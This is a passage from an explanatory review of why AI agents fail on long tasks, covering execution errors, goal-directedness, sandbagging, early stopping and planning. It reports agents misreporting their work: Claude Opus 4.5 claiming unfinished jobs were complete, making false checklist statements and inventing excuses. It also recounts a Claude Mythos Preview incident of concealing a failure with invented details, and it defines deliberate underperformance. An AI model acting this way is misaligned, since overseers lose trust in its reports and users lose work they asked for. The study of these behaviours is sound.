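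Sinha and colleagues suggest instead that the models know the right plan, because they follow it for many moves, but make mistakes carrying it out. This would explain why the algorithm didn't help, since the models already had it. It also explains much of the sudden collapse, as each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the chance of success. A model that gets 99.7% of moves right would solve 91% of five-disk puzzles, 46% of eight-disk puzzles and 5% of ten-disk puzzles.

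That reading fits Tower of Hanoi better than a general inability to reason does, but a constant error rate doesn't fully explain the results. If errors typically begin around move 40 with eight disks, the same rate would spoil about half of the 31-move solutions, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always got right. The same model got past move 100 with ten disks but failed before move 50 with 12. The size of the puzzle must therefore affect the error rate per move, perhaps because the model has more disks to track. Execution errors also can't easily explain failures on an 11-move River Crossing puzzle, where the hard part is finding a legal sequence. A correct program for Tower of Hanoi doesn't show whether the failures come from reasoning or execution either, because the algorithm is in many textbooks and writing it is a different task from following it.

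### Why errors rise within runs while the fitted hazard falls

Sinha and colleagues found that models without reasoning make errors more often as a run goes on, whereas the hazard in Hamilton's curves falls as tasks get longer. These results are compatible because Sinha and colleagues followed the same kind of step through one run, while Hamilton's curves compare different tasks. The mix of easy and impossible tasks could therefore cause the fall in hazard.

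Suppose the hazard within each task follows a Weibull curve with shape k, and tasks differ in difficulty. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a fitted shape of 0.6 across all tasks then shows only that k is at least 0.6, so the hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant hazard (k = 1), and the fitted shape was still 0.53.

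Repeated runs of the same task contain the missing information. Let Z stand for how difficult a task is for the agent, beyond what its length t would suggest, and let s be a fixed scale. The agent's chance of success on that task is

p = exp(−Z · (t/s)ᵏ).

If runs are independent, the chance that two runs of the task both succeed is

p² = exp(−2Z · (t/s)ᵏ) = exp(−Z · (2^(1/k) · t/s)ᵏ).

This is the chance that one run succeeds on an equally awkward task that is 2^(1/k) times as long. The same relation holds for averages over all tasks if Z has the same spread at every length. A tester can therefore estimate k by comparing how often agents succeed in one run with how often they succeed in both of two runs.

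| Hazard within a task | k | Two successes on one-hour tasks are as likely as one success on tasks of |
|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.5 | 4 hours |
| Constant | 1 | 2 hours |
| Rising | 2 | 1.4 hours |

Zhao applied a version of this method to METR's published runs and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In METR's earlier data, the estimates pointed to a rising hazard for all five leading models, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. In the newer data, they did so for three of the five leading models that allowed this comparison. But when Zhao used all pairs of runs and kept only tasks that METR had timed people on, the estimates didn't point to a rising hazard for any of the ten leading models.

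An independent analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao cites, suggests the same thing. Merlet Echavarría estimated how short tasks must be for an agent to have a 50% chance of succeeding on all four of four attempts. That length was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, whereas a constant hazard would make it four times shorter.

These estimates still don't show that agents make more mistakes as they work. They depend on treating a two-hour task as a one-hour task that continues for another hour, but METR never ran the same task at two lengths. If a task's difficulty grows faster than the time it takes a person, k comes out above 1 even if no run gets worse as it goes on. The estimate also rises when an agent always passes some tasks and always fails others, as GPT-5 often did. Those failures may come from a skill the agent lacks.

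To settle the question, testers would have to run the same task at several lengths and repeat each length several times, as Sinha and colleagues did with the running sum. Until someone does this for current agents on real work, the falling curve doesn't justify trusting an agent more after it has worked for an hour without failing.

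## Finding out whether the model is trying

A model may also fail at a long job because it doesn't use abilities it has. In the fly study, for example, the agents wrote simpler code for the full pipeline than for the same stages alone, and left most of their time unused. Testing for this requires a definition of low effort that doesn't depend on guessing what goes on inside the model.

A model is putting in low effort when it has shown an ability on a separate step, has the chance to use it in the larger task, and gets a worse result because it doesn't use it. This definition covers only behaviour and doesn't imply that the model is bored or unwilling.

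Suppose an agent has to find the tallest of several blocks with an unreliable ruler. It measures each block once, picks the wrong one and stops. Any of these could be the reason:

- Inability: the agent can't combine several readings while keeping track of several blocks.
- Low effort: the agent can do this but settles for one reading.
- Deliberate underperformance, which researchers often call sandbagging: the agent picks the wrong block on purpose, perhaps to look less capable than it is.

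The score is the same in each case, so the tester has to change the conditions to tell the cases apart. Telling the agent to take ten readings of every block should help a lot if it was making little effort, and much less if it can't keep track of them. If the agent is failing on purpose, its results may depend on what it expects people to do with them, so the tester can keep the task the same and change the stated consequences of a high score. Comparing the steps with the whole task won't reliably expose deliberate underperformance, because a model that hides an ability in the whole task may also hide it when the steps are tested separately.

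### Four tasks with blocks

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure unused ability directly. They define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its resources and abilities to pursue the goal it was given. In March and April 2025 they tested eight models: three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models worked in a simulated world with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall.

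| Task | What the model had to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks, then build the tallest possible tower from two of them | Estimating the height of one block |
| Cognitive effort | Divide all the blocks, whose heights it knew, into two towers of nearly equal height | Listing the possible arrangements, working out their heights, choosing the best |
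| Plan and execute | Do the same, but also build the towers move by move | The same three, plus building a specified arrangement |
| Combined | Do the same, but measure the blocks first | All five |

When the models had to build two towers, the researchers also gave each action a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one and added a 20% chance that an irrelevant Wikipedia passage would appear.

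The ruler's readings varied around the true height with a standard deviation of 10%. A model that takes one reading each of an 8 cm block and an 8.5 cm block will put them in the wrong order about a third of the time. Averaging nine readings of each reduces that to about a tenth. The prompt stated that readings were noisy, that repeating them would help, and that there was no limit on the number of readings.

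### Working out what full use of ability would achieve

The researchers ran every task and every separate test 30 times for each number of blocks. They then used each model's errors on the separate tests to simulate how well it would do if it used its abilities fully. For the two-block tower, the simulation worked like this:

1. Take the true block heights from one of the model's real runs.
2. Add to each height an error the model made when estimating a height was its only task.
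3. Choose the two blocks that now seem tallest, and record their true combined height.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the average.

They also simulated an agent that picks two blocks at random. The model's score is then

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (full-ability result − random result).

Suppose random choice gives an average tower of 15.0 cm, full use of the model's measuring ability would give 18.0 cm, and the model builds towers averaging 16.8 cm. Its goal-directedness is (16.8 − 15.0) / (18.0 − 15.0), or 0.6. This means the model achieved 60% of the improvement over chance that its measuring ability made possible.

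A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, so a model that measures badly can score 1 even if its towers are far from perfect. A score above 1 means the separate tests underestimated the model's abilities. The formula resembles the composition gap, but it suits tasks with degrees of success rather than a simple pass or fail.

### Fewer measurements in a larger task

Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They seemed to fall slightly short on the information-gathering and combined tasks, but the margin of error was too wide to be sure.

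Every model took significantly fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run of the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and noted that it should probably take more readings. It then wrote "However, for now, I'll proceed" and built a poor pair of towers.

Taking fewer readings can also be sensible. In another run, the same model measured four blocks once each, then took three more readings of each of the two that seemed tallest. It averaged 2.5 readings per block and built the best possible tower. The goal-directedness score allows for this because it depends on the tower, not the number of readings. Most models took fewer readings and also built worse towers than their measuring skill allowed.

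Like the ability to measure, the ability to build went unused. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement, but did no better than the other models when they also had to choose the arrangement. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. The evidence is modest, though, because it comes from only eight models in one toy world.

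Everitt and colleagues also checked whether the larger task's longer context caused the shortfall. They led the Gemini models through the subtasks in a single conversation, asking for the height of one block, then the next, and finally for the tower. The context was at least as long as in the whole task, but the models generally did better than on the whole task, and often as well as in the separate tests. The main exception was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which got worse in the long conversation on the combined task with four or more blocks. Context length doesn't explain most of the shortfall in these models. But the researchers' questions also told the models what to do next, so having a plan may partly explain the improvement.

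### How much encouragement helps

The researchers also added encouragement or discouragement to Gemini 2.0 Flash's instructions for the information-gathering task. Telling it to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model performed well below what its measuring skill made possible.

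*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar imbalance on a much wider range of tasks, including programming, summarising and creative writing. The researchers put short messages in front of each task for five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. One message promised $1,000 for success, and another said that the task was probably too difficult and there was no point in trying hard. Discouraging messages reliably led to shorter and worse answers, while encouraging ones helped only some models.

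This may be partly because telling a model there is no point in trying hard is close to telling it to do less. Whatever the reason, a tester who urges a model to try harder and sees no improvement has learned little about whether the model can do the task.

Asking a model how motivated it is doesn't establish whether it is trying either. When Nahum and colleagues repeated the question, the models rated their motivation consistently, and higher ratings went with better work. But the average correlation between a model's rating before a task and the quality of its answer was only 0.33, so the ratings accounted for about a tenth of the variation in quality. Another language model judged that quality, which adds uncertainty.

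### When a low score doesn't mean low effort

The goal-directedness score measures effort only if the model understands how the parts of the task fit together. A model that doesn't realise it should measure the blocks before choosing between them has a planning problem. Everitt and colleagues read the records and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, but on three of the four tasks the prompt had to include a hint that the models' first idea for an arrangement might not be the best.

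The score also assumes that the separate tests need less persistence than the whole task. If a model takes too few readings even when measuring is its only job, the simulation underestimates its ability. If the model in the example above could have reached 19.0 cm by measuring more carefully, its score should have been 0.45 instead of 0.6. The error can also go the other way, because a larger task sometimes gives a model more opportunities to notice and correct its mistakes.

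Developers may also have trained a model to give short answers and finish quickly, which conflicts with taking dozens of readings. A low score would then reflect a choice the developers made in training. Users who pay by the token may prefer a model like that, as long as they know it could do better.

Ability can still distort the score, even though the formula is meant to allow for it. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that a model may fail consistently because of limited ability rather than a lack of direction. The formula accounts only for the abilities the separate tests cover, and none of those tests required a model to keep five uncertain heights in mind and decide which block most needed another reading. A model that can't do this would seem to be making little effort. The check on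 context length partly answers this objection, since the Gemini models had to remember the earlier heights, but it didn't test the decision because the researchers chose which block came next.

Arghal and colleagues therefore studied a model's internals as well as its behaviour. They had gpt-oss-20b move through a grid to a goal square. They showed it the whole grid because even leading models often retraced their steps when part of a grid was hidden, and the researchers couldn't tell whether this was because the models lacked the ability to do better. The model chose the best move less often on larger grids and on grids with more walls, as one would expect if its ability were limited.

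The researchers then trained small programs to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its internal activity. The map roughly showed the model's position and the goal, and the model's moves broadly fitted it. A wrong move that fits a wrong map looks much more like a mistake than a lack of effort. But some wrong moves had another cause. When the grid contained a key but no door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key.

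This method requires access to a model's internal activity, so outside testers can't use it on closed models. Everitt and colleagues' scores are also limited because they cover no reasoning models. The researchers tried some, but the models often made up the simulated world's replies instead of waiting for them. Most agents now run on models that reason before they act, so the published scores are little evidence of how common low effort is today.

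### Agents that stop early

Larger studies often find that agents declare a task finished too soon. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models on 47 simulated cases in which an agent helps a patient get care or equipment from insurers, clinics and suppliers. Of the 1,053 runs that didn't achieve every required outcome, 71% ended because the agent declared the case closed, and 21% reached the 150-action limit. The agents had nearly always done some of the work. When an agent's final report clearly claimed the case was complete, the claim was false 32% of the time.

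Many of these early endings probably weren't due to low effort, although they look that way. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two of the models a verified route through each case, the share of runs that achieved every outcome without breaking a rule rose from 30% to 91% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44% to 97% for Muse Spark 1.2. Both models would finish a long case when they knew what it involved. But the route also worked as a checklist, which made it harder to mistake a half-finished case for a finished one. The results therefore don't show how much of the improvement came from better planning and how much from persistence.

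The amount of computation also mattered. At a lower reasoning setting, the two models' pass rates fell to 11% and 17%. A tester who chose that setting to save money could easily conclude, wrongly, that the models lacked the ability.

Some models stop early far more often than others on the same tasks. In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), where agents write a complete software project from a description, Qwen3-Thinking declared itself finished within 100 turns on 49% of the tasks, GPT-5 on 13%, and Claude Sonnet 4 on none. On most of the remaining tasks, GPT-5 never declared itself finished at all. These differences suggest that training affects when a model stops, although the models also differ in how well they judge their own progress.

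An agent may also stop because it misunderstands what people expect of it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which qwen3.7-max had to carry out a whole research task. After about 65 seconds, it had written a hypothesis and a way to test it. It then announced that it had finished the first stage and was ready for its next instruction. The study calls this giving up, but the model may have expected a person to approve each stage. A tester can check this by replying that there will be no further instructions.

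Coding agents often keep working after they have fixed the problem. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved an agent's code after every step while it fixed faults in real software, then ran the official tests on each version. In successful runs on one set of Python tasks, Claude Haiku 5.5 took a median of 54% of its steps after its code was correct, and GPT-6 Luna took 36%. The agents studied spent most of those extra steps checking their work. In 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct fix, depending on the model and tasks, the agent later broke it and submitted a wrong answer.

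This is good evidence that agents don't stop early on every kind of work. But Cim and colleagues measured the delay only in runs that succeeded, so they would have missed any agent that gave up before reaching a fix. Agents working on software can also run tests, which give them a reason to continue and show them when to stop, but much other work has no such tests.

### One expert's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6

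The most detailed description of low effort in long jobs comes from one user, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Greenblatt described months of work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Greenblatt uses "misaligned" to mean that a model doesn't genuinely try to do what people ask of it.

On large jobs with loose instructions, Opus 4.5 regularly left parts undone and then reported that it had finished. It tended to skip the harder parts, especially those where a program couldn't easily check the result. This usually happened after a lot of work, often near the end of the context window. Opus 4.6 did this less often, partly because its window was five times as large. It tended to stop at around 500,000 to 700,000 tokens in a window of one million.

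In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a style of code that lets tasks pause and resume. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. It didn't add the interruptions its own plan called for, and it did no testing. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach". When asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

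Greenblatt found that the models typically admitted to unfinished work as soon as a person asked. Asking is a useful check because it takes almost no effort, and the admissions suggest that the models could have recognised the problem earlier. They don't prove that the models knew the work was incomplete when they stopped, since the question may have prompted them to look again or hinted at the answer. Greenblatt noticed that models sometimes took a request to look for problems as a sign that there was one. A tester should therefore ask the same question after complete runs and see how often the model wrongly says the work is unfinished.

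Greenblatt then tried to make Opus 4.5 finish its work.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Instructions to work thoroughly and resist stopping early | The model often ignored them |
| A checklist to go through before stopping | Helped somewhat, but the model skipped steps |
| A second copy of the model as a reviewer | Helped further, but the model sometimes met criticism with excuses, such as a deadline that didn't exist |
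| A rule in the software that the agent could exit only after stating that it had completed the checklist | Made the checklist work much better, but the agent sometimes made the statement falsely |
| A separate planning agent that split up the job, reviewed the results and added tasks for anything missing | Helped, and kept the agents focused |

The model had to restart the checklist whenever it fixed a problem partway through, or it would skip the remaining checks. Giving it a budget backfired because it used the budget as a reason to stop. A very thorough checklist did more harm than good with Opus 4.6, which spent too long on unproductive checks, so Greenblatt used a shorter one with separate reviews.

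Reviewers sometimes believed misleading reports, and they were more likely to miss cheating when their instructions didn't describe what to look for. Their reviews were often less critical when the working agent wrote those instructions. Greenblatt estimated that prompts and reviews tailored to the problem solved about 80% of one aspect of it and 50% of another.

These attempts are more informative than the early stopping itself. If a model does the missing work as soon as the software blocks it from exiting, it had the ability and wasn't using it. The planning agent is weaker evidence because it also gave the model smaller tasks, so the improvement may have had little to do with effort.

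Greenblatt's account is still one person's experience, without rates or a comparison group. The jobs were also unusually hard, difficult to check and often fully automated, and Greenblatt expects much less trouble in ordinary programming with a person closely involved. Other users reported similar behaviour in the comments on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. One described behaviour that closely fits the definition of low effort. Opus 4.6 often rejected the proper solution to a design problem as too large a change and applied a quick fix instead. When the user insisted, the model carried out the proper solution, usually in less time than the quick fix had taken.

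### Why training might teach a model to stop

Greenblatt suggests several ways that reinforcement learning could have taught the models to stop early:

- A length penalty gives a model less reward for a longer answer, so stopping sooner pays even if the work is slightly worse.
- A context cut-off ends an attempt when the context window is full. If the training software can't shorten the record and continue, the model fails the task, and it may learn to finish before it gets near the limit.
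- Grading is unreliable when work is hard to check. A grader may notice a part that a model tried and got wrong but overlook one that it left out, so the model learns to skip risky parts and not mention them.

These are guesses, because outsiders can't see how companies train their models, but they predict different behaviour. If cut-offs are the cause, a model should stop near the end of its context window, as Opus 4.5 often did. Opus 4.6 stopped with at least 300,000 tokens left, which doesn't fit as well unless it learned the habit with a smaller window. A length penalty should encourage early stopping on any long task, even when the model has plenty of context left. Poor grading should make a model skip the parts that are hardest to check, which Greenblatt observed. There may be more than one cause.

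A tester can separate some of these causes by giving a model the same job with different amounts of context left, and by making one part of the job easier or harder to check. Comparing different companies' models is less useful. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog found that OpenAI's models "give up" far more often than Claude and wondered whether a larger length penalty was the reason. Greenblatt had heard that OpenAI's Codex was less prone to sloppy work and exaggerated reports. Both could be true, since an agent can stop early and still report honestly what it didn't finish.

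Setbacks during a run may also matter. Another commenter reported that Claude was most likely to bluff after repeated failures, and that describing a failed test as useful information made bluffing less likely. This is only one user's impression, but it fits the finding that discouraging messages reduce effort.

### Is it misalignment, inability or a bad habit?

Some readers objected to how Greenblatt interpreted the behaviour. A commenter named Sam, who works at an AI company, agreed that the behaviour was real and more common than Sam had thought, but argued that it comes from habits learned in training, not from a strategy. Sam thought current models don't pursue hidden aims or systematically cover up their mistakes, and usually admit mistakes when asked. Greenblatt largely agreed, and the original essay also says the behaviour doesn't look like intentional sabotage.

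That makes low effort a better description than deliberate underperformance for most of these cases, but there are exceptions. One commenter pointed to an incident in Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4.7, in which a version of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, never started a subtask. When the user asked why it was taking so long, the model hid the failure by inventing technical details and saying that checking on the work would delay it. Another commenter noted that this may have been a test version rather than the one Anthropic released.

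Wei Dai, another commenter, distinguishes an AI that doesn't try very hard from one that tries and makes innocent mistakes. Dai suspects innocent mistakes may be more dangerous in hard research, because people can easily notice low effort even on simple tasks. A model that has done its best can produce a wrong answer that convinces its users and itself. A tester who removes all signs of low effort therefore still has to check whether the work is right.

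Greenblatt also admits that many of the examples could be failures of ability. A model may relax a difficult requirement because it doesn't understand why the requirement matters. The best test is to give the same model only the skipped part, several times, with the files as they were when it stopped. If it usually succeeds, it probably didn't stop for lack of ability, though it may have stopped because of the long record or because it lost track of what remained.

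### Reports on later models

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 a few days after Greenblatt's essay, and commenters noted that the company had claimed improvements in several of these behaviours in its announcement. One commenter who had tried the model reported that it was less likely to do only part of a job. Neither the announcement, as the commenters describe it, nor the user's report gives a rate.

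Claims of completion are a rough measure for some newer models, but they need careful interpretation. In Vasudevan and colleagues' tests, 88% of Claude Opus 5's clear claims to have finished were true, compared with 30% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Much of that difference comes from how often the models finished. Opus 5 achieved every required outcome in 82% of its runs, so it would have been right 82% of the time if it had claimed success in every run. Haiku 4.5 finished 13.5% of its runs, so it would have been right 13.5% of the time. Both models' actual claims were more accurate than that, but Opus 5's 88% is not strong evidence that it judges or reports its own progress well.

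In April 2026, Greenblatt thought there was about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be much less of a problem within a year, and a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. These forecasts were for jobs as hard for future models as Greenblatt's were for Opus 4.6. Greenblatt expected similar problems to persist in work that even experts find hard to judge. Because the behaviour appears mainly near the limit of what a model can do, a newer model may seem to have improved only because the old test has become easy for it. To measure a change in effort, a tester has to make the jobs harder as the models improve.

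## Testing whether the model can plan and manage its own work

An agent that leaves part of a job undone may have been able and willing to do that part but managed the job badly. Managing a job, or orchestration, takes several abilities, and an agent can have some without the others. Suppose a shop asks an agent to move its customer records to a new database without losing anyone's marketing preferences. The table shows what the agent has to manage, and what happens to that management work when a tester assigns the steps one at a time.

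| Part of orchestration | In the whole job | In a test of single steps |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the steps | Work out that the job includes a backup and a search for duplicates | The tester has already chosen the steps |
| Ordering them | Back up the old records before changing them | The tester sets the order |
| Keeping requirements in view | Preserve the preferences through every later change | Each prompt restates what matters for that step |
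| Noticing a failed step | See that 300 records did not copy | The tester marks the step |
| Revising the plan | Find another way when the old system refuses a bulk export | The next step starts from correct input, whatever happened before |
| Joining the results | Make the new database work with the shop's website | The test ends before this is necessary |

An agent could pass a test of each step without being able to plan or manage its own work. A tester can check these abilities one at a time, for example by asking only for a plan, or by making one tool fail and watching what the agent does next.

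### Newman's argument about large projects

Steve Newman's late-2025 essay *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* argues that managing a project takes different skills as the project grows. It responds to a forecast that an agent able to plan, split up work and correct mistakes on a month-long project could soon handle projects of any length, because longer projects would only require repeating the same skills.

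Newman's counterexample is Scalyr, the larger of the two software projects compared earlier. When its biggest customer left, the company spent months choosing a new strategy and years carrying it out. The work included breaking changes into manageable pieces, identifying the plan's assumptions, and finding ways to test them early. The first version of Google Docs required almost none of this, because its three developers could keep the whole system in their heads. Newman thinks current AI systems are weak at picking out the relevant details in a large project, learning from the work as they do it, and noticing which of their methods are effective.

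This is good evidence that large projects demand more of people, but weaker evidence about models, which may not acquire skills in the same order as an engineer. A reader who does language-model research objected that even major projects in that field rarely take more than nine months, so AI research may be easier to automate than large software projects.

Newman's forecast is already out of date. It started from a time horizon of two hours and counted about 16 doublings to reach a project of 100 person-years. At seven months per doubling, that would take a little over nine years. With METR's 2026 figures, a time horizon of 16 hours that doubles every 131 days, the same calculation gives about five years. Both estimates extend the trend to projects far larger than any METR has tested.

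A more direct test would be to give the same project to one agent that keeps its memory throughout, and to a series of agents that each do one part and see only the finished work of the others. If the single agent does better, a likely reason is that it carries lessons from one part to the next.

### Giving web agents a correct plan

A tester can find out how much failure comes from poor planning by giving the agent a plan. Aghzal, Stein and Yao did this in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (March 2026), using 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the current deals at an amusement park. Experts had already marked the points an agent must reach to complete each task. The researchers turned these points into plans with about three goals each, and the agent had to achieve each goal by clicking, typing and opening pages.

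Even with the experts' plan, GPT-5-nano completed only 36.4% of the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 17.3%. About a third of GPT-5-nano's actions changed nothing on the page, and about a third of the web addresses it tried to open directly didn't exist. In one run where it made its own plan, it tried three times to choose the amusement park from a menu and failed each time.

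The models' own plans were wordy but seldom left much out. GPT-5-nano's plans in ordinary language averaged 5.5 goals and omitted only 4% of the experts' steps, but 29% of the steps they included matched nothing in the experts' plans. When the model wrote its plans in PDDL, a formal language that states what each action requires and changes, it did almost as well as it did with the experts' plans.

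Letting the agent make one new plan after a failure improved its results considerably, even though the new plans looked less like the experts' plans. Similarity to an expert's plan is therefore a poor measure of whether a plan will work. The similarity comparison was also slightly unfair to the new plans, because the prompt told the model to leave out steps it had already completed. Some of the improvement may have come from having a second attempt, and rerunning the old plan would have tested this.

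These were small, cheap models, and GPT-5-nano also judged the results, agreeing with people on 43 of 50 final verdicts. The study is good evidence that these agents struggled mainly with carrying out the steps, but other agents fail for other reasons. A supplied plan helped greatly in the patient cases but hardly at all in the fly study, probably because a correct plan helps most when the agent can already do the steps.

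### HORIZON: making the same tasks longer

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (April 2026), Wang, Bai and colleagues built a test called HORIZON by lengthening short tasks in four domains. For operating-system commands and databases, they added steps that the agent could not skip, such as permission checks. For websites and a simulated two-armed robot, they joined several independent tasks into one. GPT-5-mini had passed the original website and operating-system tasks in a baseline run.

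GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 made 3,132 runs, of which 1,995 failed. Success fell sharply in every domain as tasks got longer. On the robot tasks, it fell from 93% at the shortest length to 41%, 26% and 7% for the GPT-5 models, and from 96% to 26%, 11% and 4% for Claude. If each task at the second length were two of the shortest tasks joined together, and errors were independent, the GPT-5 models would have succeeded about 86% of the time rather than 41%. The percentages are consistent with only 27 runs at each length, but chance can't explain a gap that large.

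To explain the failures, the researchers had a language model read each failed run and assign it to one of seven categories.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Environment | A command fails for lack of permission, and the agent carries on as if it had worked |
| Instruction | The agent changes all file permissions, despite an instruction to leave some alone |
| Planning error | The agent deletes a backup before it has finished moving the data |
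| History error accumulation | A command fails silently, and the agent builds its next commands on it |
| False assumption | The agent assumes that every table has a column with the creation date |
| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent breaks an early rule that is still in its context |
| Memory limitation | The agent loses earlier information because it no longer fits in the context |

Wang and colleagues say that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. Their published results don't show this, because they group failures by domain and model but not by task length. Planning errors made up 65% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 47% of Claude's, while memory limitation made up 18% and 2%, respectively.

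One headline figure, that memory limitation, forgetting and false assumptions together account for 27.5% of all failures, is also wrong. They account for 20.8% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 6.6% of Claude's, and the overall share can't be higher than both. Weighted by the number of failures, it should be about 15%. Some captions attribute the same failures to GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which adds to the doubt about the breakdown by model.

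The design of a test can also determine which label its failures get. In the robot tasks, the model wrote its entire plan before the robot moved, so it couldn't notice a dropped block or revise the plan. Given this setup, it's not surprising that 95% of those failures counted as planning errors.

The evidence for the labels' reliability comes from 40 runs. Two experts' labels had an agreement score of 0.61, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. The language model's labels and one human's had a score of 0.84. These scores show that readers apply the categories in similar ways, but not that the categories identify what caused the failures.

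The categories also overlap. The table's examples of an environment failure and of history error accumulation describe almost the same event. In one published run, an agent found that a cancelled order had cost $365.42 but kept opening a page of video games instead of reporting the price. The researchers classed this as history error accumulation. They attributed a very similar run, with the same order and page, to the agent no longer having the price in its working memory.

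### Why software agents miss requirements

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development*, had agents build 50 Python software packages from written requirements. The best agent setup, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, met 53.5% of the requirements. The researchers sampled 1,000 unmet requirements from the runs that used Gemini 2.5 Pro. A language model proposed a cause for each failure, and people corrected its answers.

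| Stage | Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Omitted the requirement | 27.9% |
| Planning | Misunderstood the requirement | 22.2% |
| Planning | Chose a flawed overall design | 5.6% |
| Execution | Relied on another feature that had failed | 21.0% |
| Execution | Handled only the simplest case | 12.5% |
| Execution | Lacked the technical ability | 3.2% |
| Execution | Forgot information or planned work | 1.9% |
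| Checking | Tested its work inadequately | 5.7% |

The planning failures come to 55.8% before rounding. The paper's text gives 5.6% for technical inability, but only 3.2% fits the totals. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the main constraint is planning and understanding rather than writing code.

The figures support that conclusion less firmly than they seem to. The researchers suggest that a few technical failures may have caused many of the failures in features that depended on them. If technical failures caused all the failures in dependent features, technical inability would account for 24% of the total. In a separate classification of what was wrong with the software, 17.7% of unmet requirements had a faulty core algorithm. The researchers can't have counted most of these as technical inability, so they probably attributed many to misunderstanding. It is often impossible to tell from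 the code alone whether the agent misread a requirement or couldn't work out how to meet it.

Repeated runs are better evidence that the agents had unused ability. When the researchers ran the best arrangement three times, the agents met 796 requirements every time and another 526 only once. The agents could evidently meet many of the requirements they missed in a given run, though not reliably.

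More planning didn't always help. Adding a separate agent to design the software before development lowered the best arrangement's score from 53.5% to 32.8%. Zeng and colleagues think the developer agent followed a flawed design instead of going back to the requirements.

### What a missing requirement can and can't show

Suppose a program is required to save a backup before it overwrites a file, but the finished program doesn't. The agent may never have put the backup on its to-do list, which is poor planning. It may have listed the backup and lost track of it sixty steps later, which is forgetting. Or it may have remembered the requirement but stopped work without meeting it, which is low effort.

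The finished program is the same in all three cases, and the record of the run may be too, because it doesn't show work that the agent never started. Someone labelling the run can recognise forgetting only if the agent mentioned the backup earlier. This may be why so many of the failures in the software study are labelled as omission and so few as forgetting. Some of the omissions may also have resulted from low effort. The Gemini 2.5 Pro agents used only about 80 of their 200 steps, and Zeng and colleagues suspect that they often submitted their work too early.

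*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that you can't distinguish the cause of a failure from something that merely happened alongside it by reading a finished record. According to *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), the best method for identifying the step that caused a failure was right only about 14% of the time on a set of failed runs called Who&When.

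The tester can learn more by changing one condition and running the agent again.

| Change | What it suggests if the agent now adds the backup |
|---|---|
| Ask for only the backup feature, using the agent's unfinished program | It has the ability |
| Give it a complete list of tasks once, at the start | It had failed to find the step |
| Keep the same list in view throughout | If the list at the start was not enough, it had lost track of the step |
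| Keep the list in view and refuse its first attempts to finish | If the list alone was not enough, it was stopping too early |

Each change needs several runs, plus unchanged runs for comparison. The refusal shouldn't name the missing feature, because naming it would also remind the agent. The list of requirements has to stay in view during the last test, because otherwise an agent that had forgotten a requirement could use the extra time to reread them. More than one change may help, because the same agent can both plan badly and stop early.

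The comparison is cleaner when every version starts from the same point in a failed run. *ReplayRCA* (2026) does this by repeating the recorded actions and checking that every result is identical. It then lets the agent continue five times from the original action and five times from a replacement, and measures the difference in success. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) keeps the run so far unchanged and edits only the information the model can see at one decision. This suits testing for forgetting, because the tester can make a requirement visible again and change nothing else.

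The unchanged runs matter because agents sometimes succeed on a second attempt. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible for a failure if at least one replacement for it leads to success. If an agent would succeed in 20% of unchanged reruns, five replacements that make no difference would still produce at least one success 67% of the time. The restored run also has to match the original closely, and *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) examines this problem for coding agents. Testers usually can't restore a live website to an earlier state, so they need a simulated copy.

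### Replanning when tools fail

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents notice failed steps and revise their plans. The agents answered questions for a simulated retailer using tools from a collection of 1,665, each of which turns one kind of information into another. An agent could see only the tools its searches returned, and had to chain at least five of them to get from the information in the question to the answer.

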